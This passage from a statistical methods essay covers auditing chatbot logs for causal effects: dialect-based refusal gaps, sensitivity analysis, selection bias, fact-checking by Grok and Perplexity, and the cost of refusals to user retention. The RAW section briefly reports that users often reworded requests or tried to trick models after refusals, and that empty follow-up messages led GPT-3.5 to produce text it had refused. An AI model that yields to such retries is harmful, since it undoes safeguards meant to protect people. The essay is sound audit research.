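The usual solution is an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The auditor can use these numbers as the variables W in the refusal and propensity models. In text matching, the auditor instead pairs each of B's prompts with the nearest of A's and drops pairs that are too far apart. It is worth having people read a sample of the pairs. "How much paracetamol can I give a 12-kilo child?" and "How much paracetamol can I give a 12-year-old child?" may have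 very similar embeddings even though the safe answers are very different.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish missing information that was never in the text, such as facts about the writer, from information that a human reader could find in the text but that is lost when the text is reduced to numbers. The second kind is the more serious problem for an audit of a system's output, because a trait of the writer that never reached the model cannot have changed its response.

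An embedding can also encode too much, such as the dialect along with the request. If it does, the nearest neighbors of B's prompts will mostly be other prompts from B, and the propensity model will identify the group almost perfectly. The auditor might rewrite all prompts in one dialect before computing the embeddings, but the rewriter may misread B's dialect too.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael study how a language model will perform on texts unlike those it learned from. Their formula has the same structure as AIPW for the treated, with A's prompts in the role of the old texts and B's in the role of the new ones. They also give a limit on the error that missing information can cause. In the worst case it is

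C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The auditor can calculate σ, the typical size of the refusal model's errors on A's prompts, and ν, the square root of the average squared weight. C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in refusals that the missing information would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which it would raise the average squared weight. These two are unknown, so the auditor has to try plausible values, for example values estimated by leaving out a recorded variable.

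In the refusal table, σ is 0.22 and ν is 1.41, so the error is at most about 31 points times C_Y times C_D. Missing information could account for the whole 3.0-point gap if C_Y² and C_D² were each about 10%. The content of a prompt that a two-level risk score ignores could easily matter that much, so I would not put much trust in the 3.0-point gap until the auditor had also adjusted for the text.

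### Overlap

Adjustment also needs overlap. If only B makes some kind of request, the propensity score e is 1 for those requests and the weight e / (1 − e) is infinite. More often, nearly all requests of some kind come from B, which makes the weight very large and is easier to overlook.

A useful check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the refusal table, A's 1,000 weighted prompts give about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones. If A had sent 990 low-risk prompts and only 10 high-risk ones, each of those 10 would represent 60 of B's, and the effective sample size would be about 28. A single refusal among the 10 would then change the estimated refusal rate by 6 percentage points.

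Dropping prompts that have no good counterparts makes the estimate steadier but changes the estimand, as it did when the auditor used each of A's prompts only once. If most of the dropped prompts are B's riskiest requests, the only group for which the table shows a gap, the estimate will miss much of what the auditor was looking for.

### Negative controls

An auditor cannot prove selection on observables from logs, because it is an assumption about variables that nobody recorded. A negative control can sometimes show that the assumption is false. The auditor picks an outcome that the treatment cannot affect and runs the same adjusted comparison on it. If the comparison shows a gap, something other than the treatment differs between the groups.

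Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, use negative controls to test experiments in which language models simulate users. They give two simulated users the same persona and have each talk to a different chatbot. They then ask both simulated users about stable traits that the persona didn't specify, such as race. Talking to a chatbot can't change a real person's race, so if the answers differ between the two chatbots, the simulated users no longer represent the same person. They found such differences in several model families.

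In their account, a good negative control must be unaffected by the treatment and sensitive to the hidden differences that worry the researcher. The second requirement is easy to forget, but if the control is only weakly related to those differences, the groups may look more alike than they are.

For the refusal table, an auditor might count the prompts that contain a name from a fixed list of dangerous chemicals. Writers of both dialects presumably spell these names the same way, so dialect shouldn't affect the count, but riskier requests would raise it. If, after adjustment, 9% of B's prompts and 6% of A's contain one of the names, B's requests are probably riskier than the score indicates. Time of day would be a poor control because it has little to do with risk.

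The same check works for the effect of a refusal on the user. A refusal today can't change how many messages someone sent yesterday. If, even after adjustment, people who got refusals had sent fewer messages the day before than people who didn't, they were probably less keen users to begin with.

### Rosenbaum's Γ

Rosenbaum also devised a way to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result from matched pairs. If matching has worked, the two prompts in a pair were equally likely to be the one from B. Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which a hidden difference could multiply these even odds, so Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding.

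In an invented set of matched pairs, each with one prompt from each group, the system refused exactly one prompt in 100 pairs. The analysis keeps only these, because pairs with two refusals or none don't show which group fares worse. In 65 of the 100, the refused prompt came from group B. If dialect had no effect and there were no hidden difference, a count of at least 65 would be as likely as getting at least 65 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. A hidden confounder could bias the coin, making the chance of heads as high as Γ / (1 + Γ).

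| Γ | Highest chance that the refusal in a pair goes to B | Highest chance of 65 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1.25 | 56% | about 4% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 18% |

The result remains statistically significant at the usual 5% level with a hidden confounder of Γ = 1.25, but not with one of Γ = 1.5. It loses significance at about 1.3, so it is fairly fragile. The result is not convincing if B's requests could easily differ from A's in some way that raises the odds by half. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the hidden factor also determines almost perfectly which prompt the system refuses, so a real confounder with the same Γ would usually weaken the result less.

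### Selection into the log

Many logs keep only some conversations, such as those a classifier flagged or a user reported. If the treatment affects which conversations get into the log, adjusting for recorded variables may not remove the resulting bias.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, studied this problem in New York police records. The records cover about 5 million pedestrian stops between 2003 and 2013 and show whether officers used force, but they omit people whom the police saw and didn't stop. Suppose officers stop white people only for something serious, such as an assault, but stop Black people for much less. The white people in the records will then be more dangerous on average, so officers may use force on a larger share of them, and a researcher could conclude that the police are biased against white people.

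The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose that groups A and B each send 900 harmless prompts and 100 risky ones. A classifier flags all the risky prompts, and also flags 150 of B's harmless prompts because it misreads B's dialect. The model refuses half of the flagged risky prompts and a tenth of the flagged harmless ones. It never refuses an unflagged prompt, and the log keeps only flagged prompts.

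| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts | 100 | 250 |
| Refusals | 50 | 65 |
| Refusal rate in the log | 50% | 26% |

The system refused 15 more of B's prompts, all harmless, yet in this log it appears to favor B by 24 points.

Knox and colleagues show how to correct such a comparison. Some of the stops of Black and Hispanic people would not have happened to a white person in the same situation. In those cases, officers would have used no force against the white person, whereas the ordinary comparison assumes that they would have used it at the same rate as in recorded stops of white people. The correction for the effect on the treated is therefore to add

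(share of the minority group's stops that happened because of race) × (rate of force in recorded stops of white people)

For the chatbot, 150 of B's 250 flags, or 60%, came from the dialect, and A's refusal rate in the log is 50%. The corrected gap is −24 + 0.6 × 50 = 6 points, or 15 extra refusals out of 250.

The log doesn't show the 60%. For New York, Knox and colleagues took their figure from an earlier study of police stops, whose results imply that about 32% of stops of Black people happened because of race. Another study had found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of stops of Black people, which implies a share of at least 34%. The two estimates roughly agree, although the methods are quite different.

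The correction made a large difference. An ordinary adjusted analysis, following a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, attributes about 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people to race. The corrected figure is 39%. The number of people handcuffed because of their race rises from about 10,000 to 56,000. (In one table, as a *Corrigendum* (2026) explains, the figures for Black people used a share of 35% instead of 32%, which doesn't affect the conclusions.)

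They found a second kind of selection in Fryer's analysis. When he studied more serious force, he dropped the stops in which officers had used only milder force. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of the cases in which officers had used any force.

The correction requires four assumptions. Officers must record every use of force, and they must never stop a white person whom they would have ignored if that person were Black. Force must be at least as likely in stops that would have happened whatever the person's race as in stops that depended on race. People of different races must be comparable when their recorded circumstances are the same. Knox and colleagues call the last assumption strong but point out that every study of this kind needs it. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) relaxes some of these assumptions by using estimands that allow for certain forms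 of unmeasured confounding.

Even the corrected figures describe only people the police stopped. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) argues that such figures can't be used to infer the effect of race across all encounters. Its reanalysis of the New York data suggests that an ordinary analysis may understate the effect of race on the risk of police violence by a factor of 10 or more.

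Gaebler and colleagues are more optimistic about selected records, but they ask a narrower question, which covers only the prosecutor's decisions and not the earlier arrests. For the chatbot, the equivalent question is whether the model treats flagged prompts differently by dialect. It doesn't for the risky ones, since it refuses half of them from either group. B's flagged harmless prompts can't be checked this way, because A has none to compare them with. The approach suits chatbots better than police, because a chatbot's log can be complete, while no record includes everything that made an officer suspicious. But an auditor who reported only that the model was fair would miss the 15 extra refusals, which are what B's users would notice.

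A platform can fix the problem much more easily than a police force. Knox and colleagues show that the average effect over all encounters can be calculated from two additional numbers, the total encounters for each group. They propose counting passing cars with highway cameras. A chatbot company only has to count the conversations it didn't flag. With 1,000 prompts from each group, the refusal rates are 6.5% for B and 5% for A, a gap of 1.5 points.

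Selection can also create a gap at a stage where the system treats both groups alike. Suppose that half the users in each group are determined and half are casual. The system refuses 40% of B's first messages and none of A's, and casual users leave after a refusal. It then handles second messages without regard to group, refusing 20% of those from determined users and 4% of those from casual ones. The refusal rate for second messages is 12% for A and 14% for B. An auditor who looked only at second messages would wrongly conclude that the system discriminates there, when B's rate is two points higher because some of its casual users have already left.

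### An audit of AI companions

Chu and colleagues studied effects on the output of AI companions. They used 145 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and 386 from people recruited to talk to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. A language model sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress about outside events or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. For each chatbot, they estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message.

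This adjusts for the category of the latest message, much as exact matching on the risk score does. The differences between users within a category could be large. After messages about outside distress, GPT-4.1 was 27 points less likely to ask a follow-up question if the user had high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. Replika was 26 points more likely to ask such users a follow-up question about inner distress.

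These comparisons are descriptive, because five categories can't capture how differently the groups may write. The groups are also small, with only 12 conversations from users weakly attached to Replika. Chu and colleagues say their estimates support claims about how the systems respond, but not about why they respond that way.

They tested 518 differences between groups of users. Only five passed their strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and all five concerned the conversation's topic rather than the user's traits. The largest was on messages that showed no vulnerability, where Character.AI gave less advice in personal conversations than in coding conversations, by 46 points. This is unsurprising, but it suggests that topic could confound the comparisons between users.

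The four-week decline in GPT-4.1's follow-up questions is better supported. After messages about inner distress, the rate of these questions fell by about 8 points each week. Chu and colleagues recalculated the rates using the first week's mix of message categories throughout, and the decline remained. This is the same kind of calculation as weighting A's prompts to B's mix. People may still have written differently within each category as the weeks passed. The chatbot also remembered earlier sessions, so by the fourth week it was responding to a longer history.

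To estimate how a user's depression affects the replies, an auditor would have to match on the text of the messages and on the history, and would need many more conversations. But matching too closely on the writing would be over-adjustment, because the chatbot may have no other evidence of the depression.

### Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity

On the social media platform X, people can tag an AI chatbot in a reply and ask whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all 1,671,841 such requests made in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They compared the requests by the political party of the person asking and of the post's author, then added a survey experiment.

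| Comparison | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks which chatbot | Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity | Description |
| Whose posts people check | Republicans' posts about twice as often | Description |
| Ratings by the author's party | Both chatbots more often rated Republicans' posts inaccurate | Description |
| Grok and Perplexity on the same posts | They agreed on 52.6% and flatly contradicted each other on 13.6% | The effect of using one service instead of the other, on those posts |
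| Deployed Grok and Grok-4 through its programming interface (API) | They agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% and 64% of the time | The effect of the whole setup, on 100 posts |
| Survey experiment with 1,592 Americans | Fact-checks moved beliefs toward the chatbot's verdict | The effect on users |

The percentages for who asks and whose posts they check, and the 64%, come from a summary that Rand posted.

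The third comparison is the easiest to misread. It doesn't show whether either chatbot is biased against Republicans. Republicans' posts may be false more often, and professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters have reached similar results, but the chatbots could still be biased. To test for bias, an auditor would have to compare posts that make the same claim but have authors from different parties, and there may not be enough of them.

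A post also enters this log only if somebody asks about it. If people question Republicans' posts on weaker grounds, the log will contain more of the accurate ones, and the gap in ratings will look smaller than it is. If people ask about only the most outrageous of Republicans' posts, the gap will look larger than it is.

Deployed Grok and the API version rated the same posts, so differences between posts don't affect the comparison. But the two may differ in the model, its instructions and the information it could look up, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these. Human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. By that standard, the API version did as well as a person and the deployed version did significantly worse, so an audit that tested only the API would have overrated the service people were using.

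The survey experiment measured the effect on the user, which was about as large as in studies of professional fact-checks. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a verdict when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The participants hadn't chosen to ask a chatbot about a post. The log itself provides no estimate of the effect on users. Renault and colleagues also noticed that people proposed far fewer Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checks, after Grok arrived, but Indicator's *Grok is this true?* quotes them as saying that the paper offers no evidence of a causal effect.

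How researchers collect a log can matter as much as how they adjust it. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) sampled 41,735 exchanges with Grok on X between August and November 2025. They classified 21.7% as fact-checking, whereas Renault and colleagues put the share at 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. The studies cover different months and languages and define fact-checking differently. Mei and colleagues also included only exchanges in which Grok replied, which it did for about 62% of requests. If Grok is more likely to answer a factual question than a joke, their sample will overrepresent fact-checks among requests.

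After 48 hours, 15% of the same replies were no longer available. Most of the deleted replies that were checked had disappeared along with the user's request. People may be more likely to delete an exchange in which Grok told them they were wrong. If so, a researcher who collected the log a few days later would overestimate how often Grok agreed with its users.

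## Using the randomness in a model's own answers

Matching and weighting can remove only the differences that a log records. For some questions, auditors can avoid this limit because a language model's answers depend partly on a random draw that nothing about the user can influence.

### Why one prompt gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities so that a token with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p^(1/t) at temperature t.

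Suppose the answer to a borderline question begins with either "Sorry" (30%) or "Here" (70%). At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "Sorry" falls to about 16%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer begins with "Here". Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a single early draw can determine whether the user gets a refusal.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At a temperature of 1.0, the label changed between runs for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent labeling. Chance matters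 mostly for borderline requests. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the models treated requests about self-harm almost the same way every time.

### What the draw makes random

If a log records the whole input, a study of the output has no hidden confounding, because a user's traits can affect the response only through that input. Such a log can also show how a refusal affects users. If two people send exactly the same input and only one gets a refusal, traits such as patience can't explain the difference, so comparing what such people do next amounts to a small randomized experiment.

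In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) formally state the assumption about fixed inputs and call it natural for systems that respond to each input afresh. They warn that it fails in multi-turn conversations, where later outputs also depend on how the user has reacted. They add that users often choose the model, so someone who likes concise summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate it highly. Random sampling varies the answer only within one model, so a comparison of GPT-4's users with Vicuna's would still be confounded.

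Repeated sampling alone cannot show how a model's output depends on a user attribute, because the attribute stays the same in every sample. An auditor could run one prompt in African American English and another in Standard American English a thousand times each and learn both refusal rates almost exactly. But if the prompts also made different requests, the auditor couldn't tell whether the dialect or the request caused a difference in the rates. To separate the two, the auditor would need the attribute signal itself to vary at random. For instance, if a chatbot randomly left stored notes about users out of its input, an auditor could compare its responses with and without them.

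### RAW and the cost of a refusal

Kireyev's method, RAW ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), relies on this randomness. The treatment is a refusal in the chatbot's first response. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message, even an empty one (the third message in the conversation). Kireyev kept only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there. The paracetamol question in the invented record, with a score of 0.02, would just qualify.

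The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and two samples of WildChat, one of general traffic and one of only risky prompts. They cover 15 models, four of which appear in two samples, giving 19 combinations of model and sample, which Kireyev calls cells. He used AIPW to adjust for the moderation score and a 1,024-number embedding of the prompt. Thirteen cells met his precision standard, which required at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 among them, and a 95% interval that was no more than 12 points wide before he allowed for repeat users.

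| Model | Log | Effect of a refusal (points) | 95% interval | Estimate from matched similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | −30.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | −11.9 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | −12.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | −3.8 |
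| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | −8.0 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 | −6.2 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | −0.1 |
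| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 | +7.0 |

Seven cells show a loss of 2.9 to 17.4 points, and in the other six the interval includes zero. The last column gives a reason for some caution about Koala-13b, whose large raw gap nearly vanished after adjustment. When Kireyev instead matched refused prompts to similar answered ones, he got a loss of nearly 11 points. The two methods usually agree much more closely, with a median difference of 1.2 points.

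The estimated loss gets smaller with each successive version of GPT-4, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. The same version of GPT-4o has a larger estimated loss in general traffic than among risky prompts. The loss from a refusal probably depends on the users and what they ask for as well as on the model, so the table is not a ranking of models.

The paper also contains a mathematical slip. Kireyev says he estimates the effect on the treated, but the formula in his method section gives the average effect over all conversations. A worked example in his appendix shows which of the two he calculated. A user asked GPT-4 Turbo for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotizes another, got a refusal and left. The fitted models gave this prompt a 55.9% chance of refusal. They put the chance that the user would send another message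 at 29.3% after an answer and 3.0% after a refusal. Refusals made up 16.32% of the cell.

- Printed formula, for all conversations: (0.030 − 0.293) + (0 − 0.030) / 0.559 = −0.32
- Formula for the treated: (0 − 0.293) / 0.1632 = −1.80

The appendix gives a contribution of −1.80, and averaging such contributions over the cell's 36,410 conversations reproduces the published −13.4 points. The estimates in the table are therefore effects on the treated, as he says.

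### The positive estimate for GPT-3.5

Repeat users are one reason to doubt that GPT-3.5's refusals made users more likely to write again, as the last row of the table seems to suggest. The 29,936 conversations came from only 10,130 addresses, and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Counting every conversation as separate evidence gives an interval from +6.0 to +10.3, but treating each user's conversations as a block makes the interval more than six times as wide. When Kireyev matched refused prompts only with answered prompts from other users, the estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9, with an interval that included zero.

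The other reason is empty messages, which made up 41% of the messages that followed a refusal in this cell and at most 5.5% in any other cell. An empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check Kireyev found that the new response frequently contained what the model had just refused to write. His analysis of labeling errors implies that about 32% of the refused users wrote again, compared with about 24% who would have done so after an answer. Without the empty messages, the 32% drops to about 19%, which turns a gain of 8 points into a loss of about 5. This calculation is rough, and the true effect could still be zero, but it suggests that the estimate is positive because RAW counts empty messages as conversation when they are effectively retries.

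Kireyev also blames unusually persistent users, noting that 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal in this cell repeated or escalated the request. But the share across all 13 cells was also 78%, so this doesn't set GPT-3.5's users apart. Across all the cells, 58% of these messages repeated or reworded the request and 20% tried to trick the model into complying. Users who keep writing after a refusal usually still want the same answer, so a small effect on whether users continue doesn't necessarily mean they were content.

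### Too little chance in Llama-2

Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, which left 757 answered prompts to compare with 1,608 refused ones. For nearly half of the prompts, the estimated chance of a refusal was above 90%. Among those prompts, each answered one has to represent at least nine refused ones.

The estimated loss was 24.5 points, with an interval 23 points wide, so Kireyev left the estimate out of his main results. Dropping the prompts with extreme scores reduced it to 18.0 points. He observes that the models an operator most wants to check for losses from refusals may be the ones whose logs contain the least usable variation.

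### Identical prompts and similar prompts

The coin-toss argument is most convincing when the log contains the same prompt with both outcomes. The *Encanto* request appears word for word in ten conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it in nine and answered it in one. WildChat's operator ran at least 99.6% of the conversations in each cell at a temperature of 1.0, and Kireyev separated the dated versions of each model, so little except the random draw could explain the difference.

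Similar prompts are weaker evidence. In one of his matched pairs, Vicuna-13b refused to "say something bad" to go with cursing at neighbors but agreed to "say something harmful" to go with destroying someone's house. The prompts' embeddings have a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, but the model may still have responded to the difference in wording, and the people who wrote the two prompts may also have differed.

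Most prompts in the logs have no identical counterpart, so the main estimates rely largely on selection on observables, with the embedding standing in for the prompt. Refusals are also quite predictable from a prompt's content, and random sampling decides only what the content doesn't. Given one refused and one answered WildChat prompt, Kireyev's propensity models assign the refused one the higher score 88% to 95% of the time, depending on the cell.

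The closest thing to a direct test uses only pairs with almost identical wording. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, these pairs give a loss of 11.7 points, close to the main estimate of 13.4. For the January 2024 version, they give a loss of 3.3 points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with a main estimate of 9.8. The pairs cover only prompts that people sent repeatedly, so their estimates need not match the main ones. Still, nearly random variation supports the November finding much better than the January one.

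Kireyev also reports a Γ above 3, normally a reassuring value, in six of the 13 cells. But in three of those six, the figure applies to pairs matched only on the moderation score, a method he considers prone to bias. Two of those three are Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, where his main estimates show no clear effect.

Identical prompts may also have been run at different temperatures, because visitors to the LMSYS site could change the temperature and the log does not record what they chose. People who adjust settings might be more persistent than others, and also more or less likely to get refusals.

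The outcome, whether the user leaves the conversation, is also a problem when the same person sends a prompt twice. In the three largest cells, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from a single address. One user asked GPT-4 Turbo the same question about a Second World War game in two conversations, left the one with the refusal and continued the one with the answer. If the refusal came first, this person may have started again in a new window rather than given up. RAW would still count that as leaving because, as Kireyev acknowledges, it measures whether people leave the conversation. An operator worried about losing customers would need to follow users across conversations.

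### Logging an answer that the user did not see

Kireyev had to rely on embeddings because his logs contain only the answers that users received. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose that operators also record, with each interaction, an answer that the system could have shown but didn't, and its probability relative to the answer shown. They call these records logged counterfactual exposures.

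Suppose a chatbot prepares two answers to a message, one that opens with sympathy and one that is plain, then picks one at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the probabilities are 8 in a billion for the sympathetic answer and 2 in a billion for the plain one, the chatbot shows the sympathetic answer 80% of the time. Any exact text has a tiny probability, but how often each answer is shown depends only on the ratio between the two.

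For user i, let Hᵢ be the sympathetic answer and Lᵢ the plain one. The estimand is

τ = E[Yᵢ(Hᵢ) − Yᵢ(Lᵢ) | the two answers differ in sympathy]

Athey and colleagues call it a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect, because it averages over the pairs of answers as well as over the users. Let Pᵢ be the probability, within the pair, of the answer that the user saw. Let sᵢ be +1 if that answer was sympathetic and −1 if it was plain. With n such pairs, the estimate is

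(1/n) Σ sᵢ Yᵢ / Pᵢ

For example, in an invented log of 1,000 pairs, half of the messages are personal and half are factual, and the system is more likely to respond with sympathy to the personal ones.

| Message | Answer shown | P | Conversations | Users who continue | Users who continue, divided by P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Sympathetic | 0.8 | 400 | 280 | 350 |
| Personal | Plain | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
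| Factual | Sympathetic | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| Factual | Plain | 0.8 | 400 | 80 | 100 |

Of the users who get a sympathetic answer, 62% continue, compared with 28% of those who get a plain one. This raw gap of 34 points is mostly because people with personal messages continue more often whichever answer they get. The weighted estimate is (350 + 150 − 300 − 100) / 1,000, or 10 points, which is the true effect for both kinds of message. The analyst can compute it without knowing which messages were personal, or anything else about the users.

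One formula in the paper weights answers that lack the feature using 1 − P where it should use P. In this example, that error would give 2.5 points instead of 10. The paper's later formula for estimated probabilities has the right weight.

The correct weight also depends on where the second answer comes from. Athey and colleagues suggest that an operator could call the model twice, show one response and compute the weights from the probabilities of the two texts. If the calls are independent draws from the same model, those weights are wrong. Drawing the sympathetic text first and the plain one second is as likely as the reverse, since 8 × 2 equals 2 × 8. Each text therefore had an even chance of being shown, and P is 1/2 however unlikely the text was. In the example, such draws would show each kind of answer in half of the pairs, and a simple comparison would correctly give +10 points, whereas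 weights of 80% and 20% would give −22. Weights based on relative probabilities are correct only when the system picks from a fixed pair in proportion to those probabilities.

The method is very simple with independent draws, and it would suit refusals well. If WildChat's operator had stored a second draw for every prompt, Kireyev could have compared users only where one draw was a refusal and the other an answer. This would have required no embeddings, and differences between prompts would no longer have biased the result. A prompt with a 50% chance of refusal produces such a pair half the time, but one with a 95% chance does so just under 10% of the time, so Llama-2 would still have yielded little information.

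An operator that stored no second answer can sometimes generate one later, if it can run the model with the same version, input and settings as before. Athey and colleagues suggest checking that, among prompts for which 30% of the new answers are sympathetic, about 30% of the original answers were sympathetic too.

The method is still a proposal. Athey and colleagues illustrate it with a constructed example about appeals for loans, not with logs from a deployed chatbot.

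### A feature and what comes with it

The 10 points in the example are the effect of sympathetic answers as this chatbot writes them, which may differ from the effect of sympathy alone. Its sympathetic answers might also be longer. If sympathy by itself added 4 points and the extra length added 6, the estimate would still be 10. In the loan example, some appeals are more concrete than others, and the concrete ones may also tell more of a story. With simple additive effects, the estimate per unit of concreteness is

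effect of concreteness + effect of story × (average difference in story / average difference in concreteness)

Random choice within a pair doesn't separate the effect of sympathy from the effect of length, because it selects a whole text with all its features. To separate them, an analyst could keep only the pairs whose two answers differ in sympathy but have the same length. If sympathetic answers are always longer, no such pairs exist, and the analyst cannot separate the two effects using the log.

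"The effect of a refusal" also bundles together a range of texts. When Kireyev split the refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo by length, short ones lowered the outcome by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

An operator who wants the chatbot to give more of the sympathetic answers it already gives may not mind that other features accompany the sympathy, but a psychologist studying sympathy would mind a great deal. Even the operator has to be careful about how to get more of these answers, since instructing the chatbot to be sympathetic could produce answers quite unlike those that occurred by chance in the log. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by drawing answers from the original system until one has the wanted feature, so that the accompanying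 features occur in the same mix as in the log. It proves that the value estimated from the log carries over exactly if the number of draws is unlimited.

They also warn that a model's randomness is often local, meaning that repeated draws change the wording of an answer but not the kind of answer it is. If a chatbot never responds to a certain message with sympathy, drawing more responses to that message will not show what effect sympathy would have had.

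### The older practice of logging probabilities

Operators of news and advertising systems were making use of recorded randomness well before chatbots became common. Their usual question is how a different rule for choosing content would have performed, and estimating this from the current rule's log is called off-policy evaluation. For each decision, the log holds the context x, the action a, the probability π₀(a | x) with which the current rule chose it, and the result r, such as a click. The estimated value of a new rule π is

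(1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

If a site showed article A 80% of the time and article B 20%, and the new rule would always show B, each click on B counts five times and clicks on A don't count. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) covers the simplest case, in which the site picks each article with equal probability.

Such a log records how likely the chosen action was, but not what the user might have seen instead. This is enough when thousands of people see each of a few articles. But a chatbot's exact answer may never occur twice, and the ratio of a new model's probability to the old one's becomes extremely unstable for long texts. If the new model gives each of an answer's 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the answer's weight is 1.05^100, or about 131. If each is 5% lower, the weight is about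 0.006. A few heavily weighted answers can therefore determine the whole estimate.

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, where they used clicks to learn which of many instructions to give a language model. They reduce it by letting similar sentences share their results, which makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias. Athey and colleagues avoid it by comparing two specific answers for the same user, though this measures the effect of a feature, not how an entirely new model would perform.

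All these methods depend on the log containing the right probability. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) specifies that it must be the number the system actually passed to its randomizer. A basic check is to take all the decisions where the log gives a particular option about a 30% chance and see whether the system chose that option about 30% of the time. This can expose serious logging errors, but passing it doesn't prove that the log is correct.

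Errors of this kind occur in practice. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), which uses data from the news site MSN, describes editors or business rules overriding the system's choice. The log then stores the new choice with the old choice's probability. A chatbot's log would have the same error if the system recorded an answer's probability and a safety filter then replaced the answer.

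When nobody recorded the probabilities, researchers sometimes estimate them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did so for a health coach built on a language model, by fitting a model that predicts the coach's past choices from conversation features and user attributes. The analyst must then rely again on selection on observables.

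## Natural experiments in how platforms operate

A natural experiment is variation in a treatment that arose for reasons unrelated to the outcome and wasn't created for the study. One source is the random draws inside a model. Variation can also come from the everyday running of a service, as when operators store answers to save money, servers get busy, or new models replace old ones. Some of this variation is nearly as good as random assignment, but the rest is tied to particular dates, when other things may have changed too.

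### A lottery between fresh and stored answers

Visitors to compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, put one prompt to two anonymous chatbots and see the answers side by side. They can vote for one answer or declare the two equal, and only then learn which models wrote them. In March 2026 the developers began storing answers to opening prompts to reduce costs. If a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the software chose at random whether to show a stored answer from that model or have it write a fresh one. The developers wanted stored answers to appear gradually, as fresh ones do, but a bug shortened the pauses meant to slow them down. Stored answers took a median of 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh ones.

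Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used this draw in *Worth the Wait?* to estimate how the delivery of an answer affects users' judgment of it.

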